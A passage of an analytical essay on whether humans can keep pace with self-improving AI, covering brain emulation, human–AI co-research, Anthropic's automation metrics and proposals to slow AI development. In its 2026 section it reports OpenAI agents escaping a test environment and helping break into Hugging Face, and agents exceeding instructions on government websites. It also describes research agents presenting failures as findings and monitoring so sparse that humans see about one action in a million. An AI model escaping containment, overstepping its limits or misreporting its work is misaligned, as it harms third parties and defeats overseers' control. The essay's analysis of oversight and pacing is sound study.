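If AGI does come first, it could design the experiments and do the proofreading, but it would still have to wait for biological processes. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. The author estimates three to twelve months to find out how neurons change as they learn, two to four to test the whole procedure on mice, and another two to four to scan a human. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would take four times as many. Manufacturers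 now make only a few hundred comparable microscopes a year. The total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year.

AI would keep improving during even a one-year wait, which is short compared with the delays in genetic enhancement. On Chan and colleagues' schedule, AI software becomes about 13 times as efficient in the first twelve months after AI takes over AI research, and about 300 times as efficient in the first seventeen months. A five-month setback with the mice after the first year would therefore leave the first emulated person much further behind than that entire year had.

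If emulation arrives this way, AI systems rather than people would do most of the work. Whoever controlled those systems, or the systems themselves if nobody did, would have to choose to spend billions of dollars on copying people.

### Improving a mind with a brain's design

If emulation does arrive in time, an emulated person would gain from better hardware just as AI does. If all progress came from faster chips, the ratio between her capability and the AI's would stay constant, which no form of biological enhancement could achieve.

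An emulated person would gain less speed than Hanson's picture suggests. A realistic model has to update every neuron in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the calculations alone take about 11 microseconds on existing kinds of chip, which leaves about 9 for sending signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculations need. Hardware built for the purpose might do better, but at Hanson's thousandfold speed it would have to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds.

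Running each copy would also take about 20,000 leading AI chips, so the world's whole stock in late 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people. The chips needed for one of them could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

AI also improves through better software, whose efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Emulation software could improve too. By one estimate that the post cites, the brain's useful work might take only a thousandth of the computing power that a detailed model of its cells uses. If engineers achieved that full reduction, the emulation would become a thousand times as efficient. AI software improves that much in just under four years at its current pace. Any further improvement in the emulation's software would require changing how the brain thinks.

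Emulated people could test changes to themselves much more easily than Pearce's biohackers could. One of them could edit a copy of herself, leave another copy unedited and give both the same test. The two would start from the same state, so a small difference between their results would be much easier to detect than a change in one person's score from month to month. At five times human speed, side effects that take a year to appear would show up in about ten weeks. If an edit failed, she could return to a backup, but the failed copy would also be a person, and many people would object to creating her.

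Knowing what to edit is a separate problem, because the brain evolved around what cells and chemistry can do and was not designed to be easy to modify. AI engineers can discard a whole design and start again, but an emulated person who did that would lose the mind she was trying to enhance. Smaller changes are also risky. Common drugs alter memory and mood through slight changes to brain chemistry, and making someone far more intelligent would presumably require much larger ones. An emulated person could probably improve faster than a biological one, but there is no good reason to expect her to improve as fast as software that can take any form.

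### Whether the result is still the same person

Even a perfect copy might not be the person it was made from. On one view, a person is a living organism, so scanning kills her and the upload is somebody else. On another view, associated with Derek Parfit, survival depends on continuity with one's past self, such as shared memories and character, which an upload can have.

In *Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) gives a pessimistic and an optimistic argument about whether a person survives being uploaded. The pessimistic argument begins with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed. The original person walks out of the laboratory, so the upload must be someone else, and it is hard to see how destroying her brain would have turned the upload into her. The optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement of the brain, say 1 per cent each month. She goes on living her life, and no month stands out as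 the one in which she ceased to exist. Chalmers thinks consciousness would most likely survive this process. According to Prinz (2013), Chalmers does not find Parfit's view decisive but takes some encouragement from it.

Current technology supports the pessimists' view. Every method that might scan a whole human brain in enough detail destroys it, and no one can replace a living brain piece by piece. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, in which case they would be human but not copies of any particular person.

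Even someone who accepts that the upload is her can ask whether it would still be her after enhancement. If each edit is small, continuity holds at every step, as it does when a child grows up. But enough small steps could turn any mind into any other, so continuity alone doesn't limit how much of her could disappear. People who care mainly about their values or relationships might accept a faster memory but refuse any edit that changed whom they loved.

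To keep up with AI, she would have to go beyond such limits. Any part of the brain's design that she kept would put her at a disadvantage to a system without it, so she would have to keep replacing parts. Eventually, the only difference between her and an AI trained on her memories might be that she had once been human. She would have kept up if continuity is enough for survival; otherwise, the process that Chalmers calls integration would have ended in what Pearce calls replacement.

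## People and AI doing research together

The staff of AI companies already do research with AI every day, whereas enhancing people's brains would take years at best. If research goes better with people than without them, companies have a reason to keep them involved, and people may learn enough from each round of research to contribute to the next. Hsu hoped for a similar loop, but each cycle in his version takes a generation.

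### Weston and Foerster's proposal

Weston and Foerster, of Meta's AI research laboratory, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that the leading laboratories are wrong to aim for AI that improves itself without human help. They propose co-improvement instead, in which developers would build AI that does AI research with people, so that both improve.

Companies made AI good at programming by building tests of that ability, collecting training data and training models until the scores rose. Weston and Foerster want developers to do the same for collaboration. The skills they list cover a whole research project, from finding a problem and proposing methods to running experiments, analysing errors and writing up the results. People would take part in every stage of every round, and would also work with the AI on safety methods and on the values it should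 follow. Recent "AI scientist" systems write whole papers with no human help, but Weston and Foerster want to improve research rather than produce more papers.

Advocates of co-improvement, in which people and AI do research together, claim that it would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. It would be faster because AI cannot yet do research alone, and because people and AI are good at different things. Past AI breakthroughs came after many false starts, so anything that makes researchers better should bring the next one sooner. It would be safer because people who take part in every round have more chances to notice a problem and change course, whereas an AI working alone might pursue a goal its makers specified badly. AI collaborators could also help fix their own flaws, such as how easily users can trick them into breaking their rules.

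Both claims are predictions, and Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares a joint team with AI working alone. The argument for speed holds only while people can do something that AI can't. Weston and Foerster expect AI to "outpace us in more and more dimensions" and eventually to surpass people at every measurable task by a large margin. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect it to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They also envision people always remaining a necessary part of research and decision-making, but they don't explain why people would still be necessary by then.

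Training AI to collaborate could hasten the end of collaboration. An AI that can suggest a good experiment to a colleague can also run it, and every correction a researcher makes could help train an AI that won't need that correction. Developers could partly avoid this by scoring how much better the team does than the AI alone, which would reward the AI for drawing on what its partner knows. But a company that wants results has little reason to prefer that score to one that measures only the AI's own work.

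### When a team beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), combines 370 results on human–AI teams from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

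The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved on what they achieved alone by about 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by about 0.54 standard deviations.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

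A likely explanation is that the person has to decide when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can usually tell when the AI has made a mistake. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones can't spot the AI's mistakes, so they sometimes overrule it when it is right.

Suppose that when a researcher and an AI disagree, the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. If the researcher makes the final decision, she improves on the AI only if she picks the right answer more than 80 per cent of the time. If the AI improves to 99 per cent, she has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Her decisions can therefore start to make the results worse even if her judgement is as good as before.

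These results may understate how well people and AI can do research together. Most of the experiments tested decisions with a fixed set of answers, and teams did better on the few tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing. Research involves both kinds of task. Weston and Foerster could also reply that few of these AI systems had been trained to collaborate.

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength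 of the player or the machine, as Weston and Foerster would expect. The amateurs won eight years after a computer had beaten Kasparov, so people can evidently stay useful for some time after a machine overtakes them.

But the chess programs kept improving. Today a player who overrules one of the best programs during a game is much more likely to make its move worse than better. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly every game ends in a draw. Even good teamwork can't add much to a move that is already close to perfect. Research has no fixed rules or endpoint, so people may be able to contribute for longer than they did in chess.

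### Anthropic's research as a test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither number measures progress in research. Anthropic says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. A post from the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. The fourfold gain is what Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated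 R&D" section* that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

According to Anthropic, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one of the company's regular tests, Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026.

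In a more ambitious test, people and AI agents each looked for ways to have a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

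On well-defined problems like these, AI alone now does better than people alone. If the pattern Vaccaro and her colleagues found holds in research, giving people more control over the experiments would make the results worse. But Anthropic did not report how a joint team would have done on either test, which is the comparison that matters most for Weston and Foerster's claim.

### Choosing the next step

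Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It reviewed sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed several Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64 per cent of the time.

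Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. As a check, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been good, and the models had the better idea only about 20 per cent of the time.

By a rough calculation, Claude would have the better idea overall only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions were the kind that sends a session off course. This assumes that every decision resembles one set or the other, and that Claude has the better idea in 64 per cent of decisions of that kind and 20 per cent of the rest. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is also uncertain, because with a sample of 129 each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points.

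The results fit joint research quite well. A researcher who asked for Claude's suggestion at every step, and could recognize when it was better than her own idea, would do better than she or Claude would alone. But she is least likely to recognize a better suggestion when she is already confident in the wrong direction, which is when she needs it most.

### Work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a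 task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

In August 2026, 26 per cent of the work Anthropic measured was at AL4, where AI leads, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None was at AL5. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where AI collaborates. AL3 is the level closest to what Weston and Foerster propose, so joint research is now the normal way of working at one of the leading companies. But in the work that has moved up to AL4 since February, people have gone from directing to supervising.

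Anthropic measured all of this itself, using internal records that included messages on the chat service Slack. Claude helped to produce the ratings and also judged the next-step test. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements. A systematic bias in Claude's favour would distort the trend less than the level, unless newer models also judge more generously.

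Outsiders can check only part of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep competitors from learning how to go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

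### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research without a scoring rule. They used two papers, not yet published, that two research teams had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for the use of Claude, and additional computing power for experiments. Members of the original teams then graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

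Both of the agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. They had also reviewed the literature, and their first ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But they dropped the promising ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

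Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside dozens of minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a model from OpenAI and saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. They had also spent months on their own approach to the problem and might have preferred it. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors. Most of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems that the agents solved, so forecasts of what AI can't do in research may soon be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more tests with newer models.

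Even so, this is the best evidence for Weston and Foerster's claim about speed, at least for now. Kirgis and colleagues did not test a joint team, but an experienced researcher who checked in once a day could have told the agent to go back to its first idea and test it properly. That might have taken her an hour and saved several days of work on an unwanted paper.

How much this matters depends on how AI progresses. Anthropic argues that new paradigms arrive years apart, and that researchers make most progress by scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If Anthropic is right, AI could do most of the work of improving AI while still failing tests like this one. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much work at the leading companies is open-ended.

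### Human review as the slow part

If people keep doing the parts of research that need judgement, those parts limit how fast the research can go. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much more code. Suppose that engineers used to spend 10 per cent of their time reading each other's code. Reading eight times as much code with the same care would take 80 per cent of their time, and reading ten times as much would take all of it. Faster AI cannot remove this limit unless the company changes how it reviews code.

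Anthropic can review code less carefully or let AI do some of the reviewing. An automated reviewer based on Claude now checks proposed changes to its code. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes, it found roughly a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the company's website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer made the process better as well as faster.

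Supervision of AI agents has gone the same way. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Software screens every action, and a separate system later reads the records and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of the most serious. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, of which people examine perhaps one in a million. These systems check for dangerous behaviour rather than bad science, and researchers still read the results they asked for. But people can still see almost nothing of what happens in each round of research, even if they take part in every one, as Weston and Foerster want.

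Weston and Foerster's two claims conflict here. Joint research is safer than autonomous research only if people understand the work well enough to correct it, and understanding takes time. That time hardly matters while machines are slow, but once they are fast, a company must give up either some of their speed or some of the benefit of human checks.

### Why competition removes people

Suppose two companies have equally good AI. One keeps people for a tenth of the work and the other automates everything. If machines work twice as fast as people, the first company is 9 per cent slower. If they work ten times as fast, it is 47 per cent slower, and at a hundred times it is 91 per cent slower. The slowdown from keeping people grows as AI gets faster, even if their contribution stays as good as ever.

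A company might therefore remove people before machines match their judgement. If machines work at a hundred times human speed, a company that keeps people finishes about nine projects in the time one used to take, while a rival without people finishes a hundred. Even if nine out of ten of the rival's projects fail, it has ten good results, more than the other company can have.

This assumes that failed projects use no resources, but in AI research they use computing power. If each company has enough chips for only twenty projects, the rival gets two good results and the company that kept its people gets nine. Scarce computing power therefore gives companies a reason to keep human researchers, as long as they are better than AI at choosing which experiments to run. Their jobs are probably most secure in decisions about the largest training runs and least secure in quick experiments that need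 little computing power.

Companies have less incentive to keep people checking whether new models are safe than to keep people who pick better experiments. Better experiments make a company more competitive, while safety checks delay its work and mostly benefit outsiders. Anthropic says that companies have to make difficult decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure, and that if only careful developers slow down, the least careful may catch up. It was discussing a pause in AI development, but the same applies to a company that keeps a slow human check after its rivals have dropped theirs. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily a goal to pursue, but it continues to develop automated research. Companies could all agree to keep people involved, which would be one way of agreeing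 to slow down.

AI can gradually replace people in research without any company deciding that it should. A researcher who delegates more gets more done, so she delegates a little more each month. One Anthropic employee said in the spring of 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realize they have no idea what they have been doing. These are only two people, but they illustrate a problem for co-improvement. Researchers learn to judge results largely by producing them, so people who stop doing the work may gradually lose the judgement that the company still needs from them.

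### What people would have to keep adding

People improve the research as long as they are right more often than wrong when they overrule the AI. The results of Kirgis and colleagues, and Anthropic's test on good human decisions, suggest that experienced researchers still meet this standard on open-ended problems. They probably no longer meet it on problems with a clear score.

People's corrections must also improve the research enough to justify the delay. If a training run takes three months, spending a week deciding what to train adds about 8 per cent to the total time, and a good decision can easily be worth that. If better learning methods cut the run to a week, the same week of thought would double the total time. People therefore have a better chance of remaining useful if AI research continues to depend on long, expensive experiments.

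Human judgement has to improve along with the machines. A researcher who is right about today's models may be wrong about models that work in unfamiliar ways. Co-improvement could help if developers trained AI to explain its work and tested whether people made better decisions afterwards. Weston and Foerster want AI to increase what people know and can do, but Anthropic's published measurements are of what Claude can do. A company that wanted both people and AI to improve would also have to test its researchers, for example by checking each year whether they can still spot a flawed experiment without help.

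Even if people fell behind AI in every skill, they might still choose what the research is for. Weston and Foerster define success in AI as an outcome that is good for humanity, and people don't need to be better researchers than the machines to have a say in what is good for them. But if people could no longer check the results, they would have to rely on the AI to do what they had asked, and its alignment would matter more than their ability to keep up.

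## Slowing AI down so that people can catch up

Every foreseeable kind of human enhancement takes longer than a round of AI research, and joint research keeps people involved only while they contribute to it. If people can't improve any faster, people and machines can keep growing together only if the machines improve more slowly.

How much AI would need to slow down depends on how people keep up. With an uptake lag of one year, machines stay at most 16 times ahead as long as they take at least three months to double in capability. AI software now doubles about every 4.5 months, so it would be enough to keep the pace from accelerating much further. People who rely on improving their own brains would need a far stricter limit. If their capability doubled once a generation, or every 25 years, the ratio would stay constant only if machines also took 25 years to double. That is about 67 times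 slower than now, which is close to a halt.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed something close to a cap on this ratio. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as human capabilities grow. Taken literally, the proposal would make stable parallel growth a rule for the industry. OpenAI wants limits because it thinks people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

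### What a limit would have to measure

Ord suggests possible restrictions on self-improving AI, including limits on monthly gains in capability, enforced pauses at set capability levels and bans on some methods. The table adds two that others have proposed.

| Restriction | What inspectors would have to measure | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on monthly gains | Capability, on a scale that works for every company | Improve skills that the scale misses |
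| Pause at a set level | Capability, and whether safeguards are good enough to continue | Score just below the level |
| Ban on a method, such as AI building its successor alone | How much of the work people do and understand | Have a person approve everything unread |
| Waiting period before a new model does AI research | What staff use each new model for | Make many small upgrades, or call the research safety work |
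| Cap on computing power for AI research | How many chips a company has and what they run | Hide chips, or write more efficient software |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a scale for comparing companies. Language models first learn to predict text one token at a time, and their log-perplexity measures how badly they do it:

log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear when the score falls to around 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants companies to agree on a capability ceiling and stay below it until they can monitor their models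 better.

Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit would have allowed all of that progress. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pachocki himself wants to combine several measures.

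Perplexity also doesn't measure human capability, the other term in OpenAI's ratio. Regulators would have to decide whether to count the AI tools people use as part of that capability. If they did, each better model would raise human capability, which would raise the limit on the next model.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to keep any significantly more capable model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend this waiting period (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety research.

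A waiting period sets a minimum generation time. If a new model can't help build its successor for 90 days, there can be only about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and Ord's proof then rules out capability becoming infinite in a finite time. A fixed wait also matters more as the rest of the round gets shorter. Waiting 14 days adds about 15 per cent to a three-month round but triples the length of a one-week round.

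The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would postpone it by about two weeks. He stresses that these are medians of wide ranges. He also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a company that made ten modest upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable, might never have to wait.

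Amodei's rule is meant to prevent AI from building its successor without human intervention or understanding. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be easier to define, but it would also cover routine uses that go back years, such as speeding up the arithmetic on chips. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). By that estimate, a complete ban would now roughly halve the pace of improvement.

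A partial ban would require regular figures on how much of the research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of its two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The company wants every AI laboratory to be required to publish such figures.

### A long halt or a short delay

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI research altogether and enhance people in the meantime. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they write that they hope smarter people might help humanity find a way out of the danger, not that they could compete with superintelligence. The plan doesn't depend on people and AI growing together, because AI would stop improving while people were enhanced.

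The halt would have to last as long as the enhancement takes, which is about 25 years with embryo selection and longer with stronger genetic methods. Any progress on alignment during those years would come from unenhanced researchers, and 25 extra years of their work might be worth more than the enhancement.

Amodei (2026) asks for far less time in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to study, and he thinks "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

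A two-year slowdown would do almost nothing for human enhancement. A child selected as an embryo when it began would be about fifteen months old when it ended. A new brain implant might complete its first year of safety monitoring and begin a larger trial. Even on Schons's optimistic schedule, the first emulated fly would be at least a year away.

The time would be more useful for reducing the uptake lag. Two years is long enough to train researchers to check AI's work, or to pass a law and hire inspectors. Slower progress would also narrow the gap itself. If machines took nine months to double instead of 4.5, people with a one-year lag would be 2.5 times behind instead of about six. The gap would return within a year if the old pace resumed. Once AI research runs at ten times today's pace, halving that pace would still leave people about 10,000 times behind, down from about 100 million.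 A slowdown therefore helps people much more if it begins before AI research accelerates.

Lifland thinks a year or two is too short even for alignment. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China for a slowdown lasting many years. If the talks failed, he would have companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

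### What happened in 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued. In June the company came out in favour of a pause, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

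On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later passed 1,300. The signatories, who included Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

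Earlier that month, about 700 OpenAI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This led to the first of three major pauses.

| Company | What it paused | How long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its most capable models | A little over two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites |
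| Anthropic, November | Pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | To improve security and alignment; no incident |

None of these pauses stopped AI development as a whole. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after its second pause, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during its delay. Lifland's model implies that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. But Anthropic used the time to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so a delay can make AI safer even if it barely slows AI down.

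The US government has restricted who can use the most capable models, but not how fast companies improve them. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and leading companies signed a voluntary accord on safety standards.

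By December, members of Congress were proposing stricter measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026), the incoming Democratic majority could improve the chances of some AI law, but Trump could veto it.

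### Rivals who keep going

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. While Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing limits, Google released four new models in about five weeks.

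The lead also limits how much time the United States can gain by slowing down on its own. Suppose it is nine months ahead and halves its pace while China maintains its own. China catches up after eighteen months, in which American companies have made nine months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has delayed them by nine months. If the United States slowed down more, China would catch up sooner, but the total delay would still equal the original lead. Amodei's "year or two" is longer than the lead he describes, so it requires either a larger lead or slower progress in China.

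Amodei wants to extend America's lead over China by restricting exports of advanced chips and making American models harder to steal or copy. China might also slow down somewhat if it had fewer American advances to copy. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei claims and doubts that China would push far beyond the frontier. But a 25-year halt would need China's agreement, and the state newspaper Global Times has already called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

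### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A short slowdown would do less harm because existing models would stay in use, but a long halt would keep the cures from many people alive today.

Whether slowing AI down is worthwhile depends heavily on the length of the delay, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. The calculation assumes that AI would otherwise prevent all of these deaths, which makes the case against delay as strong as possible. If only people alive today count, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least 1.5 percentage points, while a 25-year halt has to reduce it by about 19 points. Counting future generations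 would favour waiting, as would a less optimistic view of what AI can cure. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they would accept either delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could support Amodei's slowdown and still reject the halt.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) reviews the difficulties of verifying a slowdown, several of which Anthropic itself raised. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many legitimate purposes. The inspection systems for nuclear missiles took decades to build.

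Large training runs still need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments could track where the chips go. To monitor work inside a company, Amodei relies on outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Six METR researchers have worked this way at Anthropic since mid-October. Zvi argues that they have less access than Anthropic promised because the company wants to protect its trade secrets. Evaluators inside one company also can't detect a secret project somewhere else.

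Inspection gives governments power they could misuse. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but not the officials who could shut it down. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, which would help, but regulators would still have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough.

### Whether restraint can last

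Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. An agreement to stop therefore lasts only while someone punishes cheating.

OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. If every company felt that way and thought the danger was real, each would prefer to stop as long as the others did. They could then hold back without the threat of punishment, but each would still need proof that its rivals had stopped. A single company that thought it could control superintelligence would have a reason to continue in secret, which would give the others a reason to restart.

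Commercial pressure also affects companies that believe in restraint. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February because its competitors had not stopped, and the waiting period it adopted in November is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone.

A cap that rose with human capability would give companies a reason to help people improve, since that would be the legal way to build a more capable model. It would also give them a reason to exaggerate how much people had improved. Companies would probably invest in training people to use and check AI, which would raise the cap within a few years, rather than in genetic enhancement, which would take decades.

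Enforcing a slowdown would get harder over time. If software efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in three years, which would be far easier to hide. Banning AI research would slow this trend, but inspectors would have to look for small research groups as well as large data centres. Inspections would also have to continue after people had caught up. If people doubled their capability during a 25-year halt, machines improving at today's pace would cancel that gain within 4.5 months of the halt ending.

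## Making human enhancement one of the AI's goals

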